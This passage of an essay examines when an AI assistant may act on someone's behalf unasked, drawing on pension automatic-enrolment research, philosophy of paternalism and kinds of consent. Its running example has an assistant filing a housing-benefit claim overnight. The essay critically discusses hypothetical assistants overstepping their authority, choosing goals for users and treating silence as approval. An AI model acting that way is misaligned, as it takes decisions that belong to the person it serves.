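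The British evidence is less favourable, because automatic enrolment in pensions increased debt as well as savings. *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* (Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues, 2024) examines its introduction at about 160,000 small employers. Over the first 41 months, automatic enrolment added £33 to £39 a month to the average enrolled employee's pension savings and £7 a month to their unsecured debt, such as overdrafts and personal loans. New borrowing therefore offset about a fifth of the new saving. But employees also became slightly more likely to have a mortgage, defaulted on fewer loans, and had slightly higher credit scores.

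The two results are compatible, because the Army figures are too imprecise to rule out an offset of a fifth. Neither suggests that automatic enrolment pushes large numbers of people into trouble. But an average of £7 could mean that everybody borrows a little more, or that one employee in five borrows as much as the pension takes from their pay while the others borrow nothing extra. In the second case, the employer has guessed wrong about a fifth of its staff, and most of them may never tell it.

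### What a low opt-out rate shows

The UK has applied automatic enrolment nationally since 2012. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Automatic enrolment*, the share of eligible private-sector employees saving in a workplace pension rose from just over 40% that year to 89% in 2024. The latest official statistics, which include the public sector, show that 90% of eligible employees, or 22.6 million people, were saving in 2025, as reported in Pensions Age's *AE-eligible workplace pension participation reaches 90%; opt-out rates edge higher*. About 11% to 12% of new savers opted out, compared with 8% to 10% a year earlier, as reported in the Department for Work and Pensions' *Workplace pension participation and savings trends of eligible employees*. In its *Workplace pension participation and savings trends* (2026), the department says that opt-outs have risen but remain low.

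Not opting out of a pension is weak evidence of wanting it, so we can't conclude that nearly nine in ten new savers want theirs. If inaction showed what people wanted, most employees at Madrian and Shea's company would have wanted the plan under the new rule, when 86% did not opt out, and most would not have wanted it under the old rule, when 63% did not opt in. Yet the two groups were similar and the plan was nearly the same. About half of the employees evidently went along with whatever the company had set up, so their inaction didn't show whether they wanted the plan. Shepard and Wagner's health insurance study found the same kind of passivity among people who had to choose a plan.

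A low opt-out rate does show that few people disliked the pension enough, and soon enough, to opt out. The strength of this evidence depends on how easy it is to opt out. If everybody knows they can opt out with one click, an 11% opt-out rate suggests that strong objections are fairly rare. But if opting out takes a paper form that nobody has mentioned, the 11% might be only the most determined of a much larger group who object.

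Madrian and Shea doubted that many of the people who stayed in were unwilling. Employees only had to choose between being in the plan and being out of it, and delay was costly because anyone who took the money out early paid a tax penalty. If reluctant people had just been putting it off, they should also have trickled out over time, but nearly everyone who opted out did so in the first month, and participation then stayed at around 85%. Participants did change the details of their enrollment, and the share still on the complete default fell from 92% to 57% over 15 months.

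The later evidence on automatic increases strengthens this argument. If employees accepted whatever happened to them, most would have accepted the increases too, and fewer than half did. Choi and colleagues count people already saving at or above the plan's ceiling as not accepting, which exaggerates the refusals at some companies. But at two of the companies, even among employees below the ceiling, only 31% accepted the first increase. At the four companies with automatic enrolment alone, about half of the people still there after five years had changed their contribution at least twice. People who adjust their pensions this often could also have left the plan, so their staying in it is some evidence of what they wanted.

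It doesn't provide enough information to estimate how many people did nothing. Researchers can get closer to an estimate in three ways: requiring people to choose, comparing choices under different defaults, and asking people afterwards.

### Requiring people to choose

Instead of setting a default, an employer can require every new employee to say yes or no. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) found that when new employees had to make this choice about a 401(k), initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when they had to opt in. Three months after being hired, they had a savings pattern that would have taken thirty months to emerge under opt-in.

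This is good evidence that many people who stay silent under opt-in are putting off the decision. Nobody enrolled these people or suggested a contribution rate. They were only required to answer, and many who would otherwise have gone two years without responding chose to enroll.

A person's answer is a poor guide to what they want if they don't understand the question. Someone who doesn't know what a money market fund is can tick a box without having formed a view. In Carroll and colleagues' model, requiring a choice works best when people tend to put things off and differ widely in what they want, while financial illiteracy makes a default more attractive. Requiring an answer mostly produces mistakes if nearly everyone needs the same thing and few can judge it. It is more useful when people's needs vary and they understand them, because the employer then learns something from their answers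 that it couldn't learn by setting a default.

An employer can insist on an answer, but the tenant can swipe away the assistant's question, and the assistant must then guess again what the lack of an answer means. The 28-point increase came from a question that people could not ignore, so we shouldn't expect a notification to produce as large an increase.

### Learning from people who resist the default

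Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, found a way to use defaults to work out what people want. They noticed that a choice against the default is easy to interpret. Someone who fills in a form to join an opt-in scheme, or to leave an opt-out one, wanted to do so.

Their own example concerns an internet company that wants to use customers' data to target advertising. When customers have to opt in, 40% allow it. When they have to opt out, 65% allow it. Suppose the company tries each rule on a separate random group, so that the groups are alike, and think of 100 typical customers:

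- 40 would give permission even if they had to opt in. They want to allow it.
- 35 would refuse even if they had to opt out, because 100 − 65 = 35. They don't want to allow it.
- The other 25 would do whatever the default was.

So 75 of the 100 customers would make the same choice under either rule, and 40 of those 75, or 53%, want to give permission. If *a* is the share who say yes under opt-in and *b* is the share who say yes under opt-out, the share of steady choosers who want to say yes is *a* / (*a* + 1 − *b*). The company doesn't need to see anyone choose twice or know which customers belong to which group.

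An agent most needs to know about the 25 who follow the default, but the calculation doesn't directly show whether they want to give permission. The share of all customers who want to is between 40%, if none of the 25 do, and 65%, if all of them do.

One way to learn what people who follow the default want is to make the decision easier and see what those who start choosing for themselves pick. In Goldin and Reck's continuation of the example, this reduces the number who follow the default from 25 to 5. Now 45% give permission under opt-in and 50% under opt-out, so the steady yeses rise from 40 to 45 and the steady noes from 35 to 50. Of the 20 people who have started choosing for themselves, only 5 (25%) say yes, compared with 53% of the original steady choosers. The numbers are invented, but they show why an agent should be careful about assuming that quiet people want the same things as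 people who speak up.

### How many of the quiet employees wanted a pension

Goldin and Reck then applied the method to the company that Madrian and Shea had studied. In their data, 49.1% of employees were in the plan under opt-in and 85.9% under automatic enrolment. The first figure is higher than 37%, probably because it includes people with longer service. So 49.1% would be in the plan under either default, and 14.1% would be out of it. These steady choosers make up 63.2% of the workforce, and 77.7% of them wanted to be in the plan.

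For the remaining 37%, the answer depends on the researchers' assumptions. With no further assumptions, anything from none to all of them might have wanted the pension. If they were like their colleagues, 77.7% did. But in groups with more default-followers, fewer of the steady choosers wanted the plan, which suggests the followers were less keen. When Goldin and Reck matched followers with steady choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race, the estimate fell to 70.9%. They also tried a model in which making a decision takes effort, so people follow the default when they have little to gain from either choice. In that model, 56.1% of the followers wanted the pension.

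So the company's guess was probably right for between 56% and 78% of the people whose silence it was relying on. That is well below the 86% who stayed in, even though this case favoured automatic enrolment, with tax relief and an employer adding half as much again. If the last model is correct, the employees who would rather have been out didn't mind much, since those who minded a lot would have left.

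All these numbers depend on four assumptions, and some may fail for an AI agent:

- The default must not change what people want. This fails if people treat the default as advice, and an assistant that has read the tenant's bank statements is likely to sound like an adviser.
- The people who face each default must be alike. Goldin and Reck could rely on hiring dates, because employees hired before and after the change were similar.
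- People who would choose the same thing under either default must really want it. Someone who would refuse a pension under both rules because they never think beyond the end of the month counts as not wanting it, which some people would dispute. Whether to overrule such a choice is a question about paternalism.
- Nobody may be contrary, joining only if left out and leaving only if put in. Without this assumption, the data show only that at least 35% of all the employees wanted the pension.

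### Asking afterwards

The third method is to act, let people live with the result, and then ask whether they are glad. It seems the most direct method and is easy for an assistant to use, but people tend to value a thing more once they own it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. Madrian and Shea mention this effect as one reason employees might stay in a plan they wouldn't have joined. An employee who says a year later that they are glad of the pension may be sincere, but might have been just as glad to keep the money if nobody had enrolled them.

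One can deal with this by also asking the people who were left out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of enrolled employees are glad to be in, and 75% of similar employees who were never enrolled are glad to be out. Then most people like what they have, and the survey is weak evidence of what they would have chosen. If instead 80% of the first group are glad and 60% of the second group wish somebody had enrolled them, most people in both groups favour enrolment, and the case for it is much stronger.

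The answer may also depend on when the person is asked. An employee who has just noticed a smaller pay packet may answer differently at 66, and it isn't obvious which answer should count. The assistant may also hear mostly from satisfied people. If it waits until a week after the first payment to ask the tenant, a tenant who was angry about the claim may already have disconnected the assistant.

### From a workforce to one person

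A housing agency could use these methods with little change. It deals with thousands of households under one rule, and it could introduce automatic payment in some districts before others and compare the results. At present it would have only half the figures it needs. If 60 of 100 eligible households claim when they have to apply, about 60 want the benefit. The agency can't tell how many of the other 40 would turn it down until it has spent some time paying everyone who doesn't object.

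The tenant's own assistant has a different kind of evidence because it can see that person's circumstances. Goldin and Reck found that employees who were likely to leave the company within two years were also more likely to prefer staying out of the plan, which makes sense because they would have lost the employer's contributions. A single default for the whole workforce has to ignore this, but an assistant could take into account that the employee has accepted a job in another city. It could also notice that the employee is already overdrawn every month and so might go further into debt by paying into a pension. In the housing benefit case, it might see that the tenant is about to move in with a partner whose income would end the entitlement.

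Tailoring also helps with the details. The company Madrian and Shea studied enrolled someone who would have saved 10% of their pay at only 3%, because it had to pick one rate for everyone. An assistant could look up the rate the person chose at their last job.

A tailored guess is hard to check. If an assistant estimates a 90% chance that the tenant wants the claim, no one can tell from the tenant's answer whether 90% was right. The company that makes the assistant could test many such guesses together by having it record an estimate before asking each user, then comparing the estimates with the answers. If users say yes nine times out of ten when the assistant estimated 90%, its estimates deserve some trust. But the test covers only the users who answered, and those who didn't may differ, as they did in Goldin and Reck's example.

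An assistant can also learn from one person over time, because it sees the same tenant make many small choices. If the tenant regularly deletes drafts they don't like and cancels appointments the assistant has suggested, then leaving something alone is a mild sign of approval. If the tenant never reacts to anything, the assistant can't infer approval from their silence. This applies Goldin and Reck's distinction between steady choosers and default-followers to one person. They caution, though, that when people face both versions of a choice, the order can affect what they do.

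The assistant lacks a rule that other people have examined. American law now requires most new 401(k) plans to enrol eligible employees automatically, and the UK has a national scheme for automatic enrolment. Legislators debated these rules, they apply to everyone in the same position, and any employee can look up what will happen if they do nothing. Researchers can find out who loses from them, as they did with debt. The assistant's rule for the tenant may be only a judgement it made overnight, different from the one it made for a neighbour. The tenant doesn't know that silence will count as anything, so it would be a mistake to treat it like the silence of an employee whose employer had announced a deadline for objections.

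An agent may also learn the wrong lesson from its own actions. Suppose its makers train it to treat every action that users leave in place as one they wanted. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, 61% of new employees left in place a default that saved 3% of their pay in a money market fund, though only 1% of the people who had chosen for themselves had chosen that. The agent would have recorded that all 61% wanted it, and would have enrolled the next year's employees in the same way with more confidence.

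## Telling help from paternalism

Suppose the assistant correctly estimates that the tenant would want the housing benefit, and files the claim overnight. A friend of the tenant might still object that this treated the tenant like a child. Patients sometimes make the same complaint about a doctor who chose the right treatment without asking them. Whether the friend has a point depends on what paternalism is, and philosophers disagree about that in ways that affect the tenant's case.

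### Three conditions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party acts paternalistically toward another, by doing something or by leaving it undone, if three conditions hold:

1. The act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person has not consented to it.
3. The only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the person's welfare, or promote their interests, values or good in some other way.

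Unasked action nearly always meets the second condition, that the person hasn't consented. Dworkin distinguishes acting without consent from acting against it, and someone who doesn't know what is happening has neither agreed nor refused. So the assistant can't defend the overnight claim by pointing out that the tenant never objected.

Whether the third condition is met depends on who gains. If a company earns a commission when its agent suggests a purchase, the suggestion may not be paternalistic, because the user's good is not the only reason for it, but that hardly makes the suggestion better. Dworkin also wonders whether "only" is too strong, since people often act for several reasons at once.

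Most of the difficulty lies in the first condition. Threats and lies clearly interfere with a person, and so does withholding information they have a right to. Dworkin thinks a warning on a cigarette packet does not. By that standard, telling the tenant about the benefit or offering a draft isn't paternalistic. Filing the claim looks like interference with autonomy, because the agent makes statements to a government office in the tenant's name and makes a decision that belonged to the tenant. This is so even though the tenant can withdraw the claim and therefore loses no options. If the housing agency paid the money on the basis of its own records, nobody would have spoken for the tenant, and the payment would be harder to call interference.

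Silence can also be paternalistic under this definition. If the assistant finds the benefit but hides it because it predicts the tenant would gamble the money away, its silence meets all three conditions.

Other definitions are wider. Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, requires only that someone act for another person's good without that person's consent. This makes almost every unasked action paternalistic, including giving someone a surprise birthday cake, so it doesn't help much in sorting good cases from bad. *Internal and External Paternalism* still requires interference but includes acts done with indifference to the person's values. That would cover an agent that interfered in the lives of everyone who met some official criterion without checking whether any of them would mind.

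### The unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to step onto a damaged bridge when there is no time to warn them. Mill thought a bystander could seize the person and pull them back, because the person does not want to fall into the river.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg called his general position on cases like this soft paternalism. It lets others protect an adult from the harmful results of a choice that isn't voluntary, but requires them to leave voluntary choices alone, however harmful. According to Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, Feinberg counted a choice as fully voluntary only if the person knew the relevant facts, reasoned soundly, had considered the matter, and was neither coerced nor emotionally disturbed. So the bystander may hold on to the walker long enough to find out whether they know about the bridge. If the walker knows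 and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets go, while a hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to keep holding on.

A tenant who has never heard of housing benefit has not voluntarily given it up, and in this respect the case resembles Mill's bridge example. But Mill's bystander used force because there was no time to give a warning and the fall might be fatal. The assistant can send a message, and the tenant usually loses nothing by waiting until morning, so in most cases the example supports only telling the tenant about the benefit. It would support filing the claim if the deadline were midnight and the tenant were on a long flight, provided that the assistant explained what it had done when the tenant landed and withdrew the claim if they didn't want it.

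Soft paternalism can also permit more interference than it seems to. Few choices meet all of Feinberg's conditions, so someone has to decide how voluntary a choice must be to count. Begon warns that the threshold people set may reflect their existing mistrust of certain groups. An assistant might accept a quick "no" from a well-paid lawyer but take the same answer from a poor tenant as confusion and ask again. The philosopher Richard Arneson also points out that some people like to decide on impulse. They would not want anyone to check how carefully they had thought.

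### A low opinion of the person

On rival accounts, paternalism is wrong because of the helper's attitude. Begon describes two influential versions. For Jonathan Quong, an act is paternalistic if it aims to improve someone's life and is motivated by a negative judgement about their ability to handle the matter well. The judgement may concern their reasoning, their willpower or how they manage their emotions. Quong doesn't count the belief that someone blamelessly lacks information as a negative judgement. On this view, paternalism is wrong because it treats an adult as someone who can't pursue their own good.

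According to Seana Shiffrin, a person acts paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement for someone else's, on a matter within that person's control, because they think their own is better. This can happen without coercion. Hiding the cigarettes of a friend who wants to quit is paternalistic because the person hiding them accepts the friend's goal but doubts the friend's willpower. Shiffrin considers reasoning with the friend respectful, but George Tsai argues that even offering good reasons can be paternalistic if the person hasn't yet had a chance to think.

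These accounts differ when the tenant never refused to file the form. If the tenant didn't know about the benefit, Feinberg's position provides no objection based on voluntary choice, because the tenant hadn't made one. Quong's exception for missing information also seems to cover the filing. But ignorance is only a reason to tell the tenant about the benefit. If the assistant could have done that but filed the claim instead, it must have had another reason. That reason may be harmless, as when a surgeon's secretary fills in forms to save time without doubting that the surgeon could do it. If the assistant filed because people like this tenant put things off or get the paperwork wrong, the act is paternalistic by Quong's definition.

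On Shiffrin's account, the assistant's basis for deciding to file the form matters. It arguably followed the tenant's judgement if it relied on good evidence of what the tenant would choose, but it substituted its own judgement for the tenant's if it relied on its view of what tenants ought to do.

An assistant can correctly predict that someone would agree to an action and still be paternalistic in taking it without asking. Daniel Groll gives the example of a doctor who fears that an unconscious patient will refuse surgery, and so operates before the patient wakes up. Groll counts this as paternalism even if the patient would have agreed. By the same reasoning, an assistant that files at 3 a.m. because the tenant might say no at breakfast has acted paternalistically, even if the tenant would have said yes.

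### Does software have a motive?

Accounts based on motive are hard to apply to an AI agent, because it is unclear whether the agent has an opinion of the tenant. One could instead consider the motives of the people who built it. Mills (2022) argues in *The autonomous choice architect* that human beings remain responsible for how such systems steer people. But hundreds of people may have worked on an assistant, for different reasons, and none of them has heard of this tenant.

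*A Third Theory of Paternalism* (Cornell, 2015) describes the same problem with laws. Some legislators may vote for a motorcycle helmet law to protect riders, others to cut health costs, and others because a helmet manufacturer gave them money, so the law has no single motive. Cornell argues that paternalism depends on what an act expresses. On this view, an act is paternalistic if it provides some benefit and implies that the helper knows better than the person what is good for them, and it is wrong to the extent that this implication is insulting.

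What an act expresses depends on its context and on what else could explain it. If the assistant files the claim an hour before the deadline, the tenant can see an obvious reason unrelated to their competence, but if it files with three weeks to spare, they may fairly wonder why it didn't ask. The relationship also matters. Cornell thinks a single forceful intervention by a loving spouse can be less insulting than constant gentle steering, because the steering suggests a general lack of respect. So an assistant that makes many small corrections every day could be more insulting than one that files a single form.

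Some philosophers doubt that paternalism is much of an insult. Peter de Marneffe argues, as Begon reports, that governments override citizens' judgement whenever they set speed limits, and that doing so implies only that people make ordinary mistakes. David Enoch argues that believing what the evidence shows about someone can't be disrespectful, even when it shows that they will choose badly. On his view, any wrong lies in acting on the belief, because respect for a person's autonomy gives others a reason to leave that belief out of their decisions. This view suits AI agents well, because an assistant that plans ahead has to predict what the tenant will do, and the tenant can reasonably care more about how the assistant uses a prediction than about the prediction itself.

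### Better off, as judged by themselves

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accept a mild form of paternalism and try to limit it. Their book *Nudge* (2008) recommends nudges, ways of presenting a choice, such as setting a default, that change what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing the incentives. They wrote that the aim should be to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

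Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, applies this test to three kinds of case:

- A professor called Edna thinks joining her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but hasn't got round to it. The university enrols her automatically, and she is glad. She had a clear preference beforehand, and the nudge helped her satisfy it.
- Ted smokes and wishes he could stop. Graphic warnings on the packet finally make him quit. He has a problem of self-control, and he admits it.
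- Mary is content with the cheap, basic health plan that she gets by default. If the default had been the expensive, generous plan, she would have been equally content with that one.

The test works for Edna and Ted. For Mary, both defaults pass, so the test can't help anyone choose between them. A tenant who has been meaning to apply for housing benefit is like Edna. But many details of the claim, such as the start date or whether payments go to the tenant or the landlord, are probably more like Mary's plan. The tenant's satisfaction with them afterwards would be little evidence that they were the right choices.

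The economist Robert Sugden's reply to Sunstein, *'Better off, as judged by themselves'* (2017), argues that there may be no single underlying preference to satisfy, because a person's preference can depend on the context in which they think about a choice. In another of Sunstein's cases, a patient called Thomas agrees to an operation after his doctor emphasises what he could lose by refusing. Sunstein supposes that Thomas will then be happy with his decision. Sugden points out that if Thomas reads a website about the risks just before the operation, he may wish he had refused. A test of whether Thomas is better off by his own judgement therefore needs some way to decide which judgement counts. As Sugden reads them, Thaler and Sunstein ask what Thomas would prefer if he were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning. Sugden thinks psychology gives no reason to believe that people have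 such hidden preferences.

In *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that a conflict between someone's choices doesn't show which one reflects the real person. Someone who saves on Monday and splurges on Friday may still be working out how much they care about saving and spending. An outsider who calls one of these choices the true preference and the other a bias is making their own value judgement.

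Sunstein replies that a great many people are like Edna, and that the test is useful even for people like Mary. The test rules out any default the person would end up disliking. Beyond that, one can look directly at people's welfare or at what informed people pick when they choose actively. *Banishing the Inner Econ and Justifying Paternalistic Nudges* concedes more to the critics by accepting that people often construct their preferences at the moment of choice, and it defends a different standard for deciding when someone is choosing badly.

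Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how common people like Ted are. In Sunstein's survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had some self-control issue. Sugden answers that the survey counted any issue, however small, and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were a nudge. He suggests looking at how many people use tools to restrain themselves. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users let them lock themselves out of their accounts, and about 3,000 did so each week, or roughly one in 900.

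Sugden's objection is weaker in some cases than in others. Most tenants would probably want an extra $300 a month however it was described. More of them might change their minds about a claim if it was first described as letting officials inspect their bank account. To test how settled a preference is, an assistant could mention both the money and the inspection when it asks. If the tenant's answer depends on which comes first, the assistant should not guess what the tenant wants.

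### Whose goal it is

Sunstein compares good nudges to a satnav, which chooses the route to a destination the driver has picked. He calls this paternalism about means, because the device is meant to find a better route than the driver would. Sugden replies that if a satnav is paternalistic, so is every hired mechanic or gardener, which would make the word useless.

Sugden seems right about a satnav that the driver has switched on, but the comparison fits unasked action less well. Suppose the satnav detects that the driver is short of money and reroutes to a cheaper supermarket. The driver wanted to go shopping, and may well want to save money, but didn't leave the choice of shop to the satnav.

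Dworkin illustrates the difference between means and ends with the example of two people about to jump out of a window. One believes he will float gently to the ground, and the other believes it is important to be spontaneous. A weak paternalist, Dworkin's term for someone who interferes only with mistakes about means, may restrain the first but not the second, because the second has made no mistake about the facts.

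If the tenant has told the assistant they are saving for a deposit on a flat, claiming the benefit serves the tenant's own goal. But if the assistant decides by itself that the tenant ought to be saving, and moves the first payment into a savings account, it has chosen the goal for them. Cases are harder when a person's goals conflict. A tenant may want a deposit but also want to manage without help from the state, and the claim would serve the first goal at the expense of the second. A stated goal makes an action easier to justify, but it doesn't cover every means of reaching that goal, so a person who is trying to lose weight has not thereby agreed to let the assistant cancel their grocery order.

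### Paternalism made to measure

*Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024), which considers what AI changes, starts with evidence that measures meant to help everybody can miss the people who need them. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people without it. Some households would pay to stop receiving reports about their energy use. Automatic enrolment in a plan could in principle do nothing for the people who gain from the plan, because they would have joined anyway, while harming people who lose from it but never get round to leaving. In all these cases, a measure's average effect can look good while many of those affected are worse off.

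Sunstein's remedy is the "choice engine", a tool that takes in facts about a person and recommends what they should choose. One for car buyers might correct for their tendency to neglect running costs. He cites research in which buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as equal to only 16 to 39 cents on the price of the car. An engine that just lists suitable options may not be paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic one makes options it rates as bad harder to choose, for example with extra clicks or an "are you sure?" message, and a highly paternalistic one blocks them.

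Sunstein suggests that AI could set a person's default to what it thinks they would choose if they were informed and free of bias. Tailoring defaults this way answers the complaint that one rule can't suit everyone, but Sugden's objection still applies, because a system can produce a confident estimate of this hidden preference for someone who doesn't have one. A choice engine usually waits for someone to consult it, whereas a proactive agent decides for itself that there is a choice to make, so it has more influence before the person has thought about the matter.

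In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that choice engines can respect autonomy and dignity, partly because they can be tailored to each person. He also warns that self-interested companies could use them to exploit people's biases, and calls for legal safeguards. In reply, the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that the greatest danger comes from choice engines working as intended. Liberals in the tradition of Mill defend free choice partly by arguing that people know their own lives best. If an AI system comes to know better, that argument weakens. People would keep every option they have now, but they might seldom have a reason to overrule the system's choice.

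Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, judges policies by their effects on welfare and finds that nudges often do better than mandates when people differ. Accurate tailoring would remove much of that advantage, because a system could impose a different choice on each person. Anyone who still objected to coercion would need a reason that doesn't depend on the system making mistakes, such as Quong's or Shiffrin's.

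In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that a relationship with an agent should benefit the user, respect their autonomy, show appropriate care and support their long-term flourishing, rather than only satisfy their short-term preferences. These aims can conflict, because an agent needs some view of a good life to support one. If that view comes from the developer, the agent may start choosing goals for the user while appearing to look after them. Users may not notice this. In the field study in Mihale-Wilson's *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (2025), people did not always see fully autonomous actions as a loss of autonomy.

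### Disrespect by leaving people alone

An agent that does nothing can also fail to respect someone. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes a dilemma for people who rely on AI to make decisions. They may lose control of their lives without help because the decisions are too complex, but if they accept help, they may lose control to whoever designs the choices. A tenant who gives up on page nine of a form has not exercised much autonomy, so respect for autonomy seems a poor reason not to help them.

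On Shiffrin's account, even refusing to help can be paternalistic. One of her examples is a person who won't help a friend put up shelves because they think the friend should learn carpentry and won't do it unless pushed. An official who keeps a form long because they think claimants should show some effort has a similar attitude. So does a designer who makes the assistant leave every box for the tenant to fill in because they think paperwork builds character.

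Forcing people to choose can also be paternalistic. Sunstein (2014), in *Requiring Active Choosing Is A Form of Paternalism*, points out that some people would rather not choose, and that institutions override that wish when they insist on a choice because they believe choosing is good for people. If the tenant has said "just sort out the details", an assistant doesn't show more respect by asking about each one.

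These arguments are convincing about help that people have sought. In the Pennsylvania food assistance trial, having somebody fill in the form made a large difference, and nobody could call that help an insult, because the people who received it had phoned first. When someone hasn't asked, offering help is usually enough to avoid neglect, because the person can then get the help and still decides whether to take it. An offer is not enough if the person is too ill or overwhelmed to answer it.

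### Questions to put to a proposed action

- Is there time to tell the person first? Mill's bystander grabbed the walker because there was no time for a warning. If there is time, the person's ignorance is a reason to tell them, and the agent needs another reason to act.
- Has the person already said no, knowing the main facts? If so, Feinberg's soft paternalist stops, even if the choice looks foolish.
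- Why would the agent act instead of asking? If the reason is that the person might refuse, the agent is in the position of Groll's doctor. If the reason is that they would dither, Quong's objection applies.
- Would the agent do the same for someone its designers thought fully capable? If it files forms for poor tenants but asks lawyers first, the difference may express the insult that Cornell describes.
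- Did the person choose the goal, and does the action damage another goal they hold? The claim may help with the deposit but offend the tenant's wish to be independent.
- Would the person's answer change if somebody described the choice differently? If it would, Sugden's objection applies, and their satisfaction afterwards shows little.
- Does anyone else gain? An agent that earns a commission can't rely on the defence that it acted for the person's good.
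- If the agent plans to do nothing, is that what the person would prefer, or does somebody think the struggle is good for them? Shiffrin would call the second paternalism too.

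## Deciding what counts as consent

If the tenant had agreed to the claim, the friend who called it paternalistic would have little left to object to. But people use the word "consent" for a signature, a nod, a failure to object and even a guess about what someone would say. In the tenant's case the candidates, roughly from strongest to weakest, are:

- Express consent to this act: the tenant reads the draft claim and replies "yes, send it".
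- Standing permission: months ago the tenant told the assistant it could handle routine forms.
- Consent inferred from conduct: the assistant explains that it will file once it has the payslips, and the tenant uploads them.
- Presumed consent: the assistant says it will file on Friday unless the tenant objects, and hears nothing.
- Hypothetical consent: the assistant asks nothing, but has good evidence that the tenant would say yes.
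- Approval afterwards: the assistant files, and the tenant is pleased.

### A plain yes

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes consent as the use of a power that people have over their own rights. If you complain that someone used your property but you had agreed to it, your complaint normally fails, whatever your reasons for agreeing. So express consent can justify even an unwise act. The tenant may approve a start date that loses them a month's money, just to be done with it.

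Agreement counts for much less if the person was under pressure or didn't understand what they were agreeing to. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, to settle a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The agency alleged that confusing checkout pages had led people to join Prime, Amazon's paid subscription, without realising it, and that Amazon had made cancelling difficult. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing, but it had to add a clear button for declining Prime and could no longer label that button "No, I don't want Free Shipping".

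An assistant can get a yes that doesn't count as consent without meaning to trick anyone. If it asks "Shall I sort out the rent?", the tenant's yes doesn't cover sending bank statements to a government office. To consent to that, the tenant needs to know what the assistant will tell the office and what happens if the figures are wrong.

### Permission given months ago

A standing permission saves the person from answering the same question repeatedly. It covers the acts they had in mind and others they would consider similar. If a tenant tells an assistant to handle "routine forms", that surely includes renewing a parking permit. A housing benefit claim is also a form, but it opens the tenant's finances to officials and may oblige the tenant to report every later change in income, which they probably didn't have in mind. When the wording is unclear, the assistant can usually ask in a few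 seconds, so it has little excuse for choosing the wider reading.

Permissions also go out of date. A tenant who has forgotten giving one won't think to withdraw it, even if they would no longer give it today. Expiry dates help with this, and belong with the other limits users can set for an AI agent.

### Reading a yes from behaviour

Mary O'Brien, a passenger on a ship to Boston, stood in a line of women waiting to be vaccinated and held up her arm to the ship's surgeon. She later sued. In 1891 the highest court in Massachusetts held that the surgeon could rely on her behaviour, whatever she had privately felt.

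Enoch gives the example of a boxer who willingly enters the ring, which arguably makes it permissible for the opponent to throw punches. Some people think boxing is so wrong that consent can't make the punches permissible. Enoch expects even them to agree that hitting a willing boxer is less seriously wrong than hitting a bystander, so consent can make an act less wrong even if it doesn't make it permissible.

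Behaviour is good evidence of consent if the person knows how others will interpret it and could easily have behaved differently. Uploading payslips after the assistant has explained what will happen next is therefore good evidence that a tenant consents, but merely opening a note about the benefit or leaving a draft undeleted is not.

The EU's highest court made a similar distinction in its 2019 Planet49 judgment. Planet49, a German company, ran an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box allowing the company to store cookies, small files that let advertisers track people across websites. The court ruled that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent, because the user might not have read the text beside it. An assistant has no better evidence of consent if it shows a tenant a pre-ticked box marked "file my claim" and files when the tenant closes the window.

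### When silence counts

Silence sometimes counts as agreement. The philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), imagines a company chairman who announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of the usual Thursday, asks for objections, and hears none. The chairman can fairly say that everyone agreed. Simmons thinks silence counts as consent only if the people present know that someone is asking for their consent, have a reasonable period in which to object, and know when that period ends. He also thinks objecting has to be easy and its consequences can't be terrible.

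A well-run automatic pension meets most of these conditions. The assistant's message about filing on Friday meets them only if the tenant has read it, and an assistant often can't tell whether a message has been read.

Under opt-out organ donation, the most famous use of presumed consent, the law treats adults as willing to donate after death unless they have recorded an objection. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, found that 99.98% of Austrians counted as consenting under an opt-out rule, compared with 12% of Germans under an opt-in rule. They also asked 161 people online whether they would donate. The share who agreed was 42% when the default was not to donate, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when there was no default. Presuming consent therefore matched what most people in this small sample said when they had to choose, although the decision was hypothetical.

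The effect on actual donations is much smaller and less certain. Abadie and Gay (2006) compared 22 countries over ten years and estimated that opt-out laws raised donation from dead donors by 25% to 30%, after adjusting for other differences. Arshad and colleagues (2019) compared 35 countries and found 20.3 dead donors per million people under opt-out and 15.4 under opt-in, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But opt-out countries had fewer living donors, at 4.8 per million compared with 15.7. Comparisons like these can't easily separate the law's effect from the effects of a country's hospitals, road deaths and religion. Dallacker and colleagues (2024) instead followed five countries that had switched from opt-in to opt-out, and found that donation did not rise.

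The main reason is probably that doctors in most of these countries still ask the family. In England, which switched to an opt-out system in 2020, families agree about nine times in ten when the dead person had registered as a donor, but only about half the time when the person had left no decision. England's overall consent rate has fallen from nearly 70% to around 60% since the switch, though the pandemic began at the same time. Wales did better, but its consent rate took almost three years to move clearly ahead of England's. Spain has an opt-out law and one of the world's highest donation rates, but its transplant organisation credits trained hospital coordinators who talk to families.

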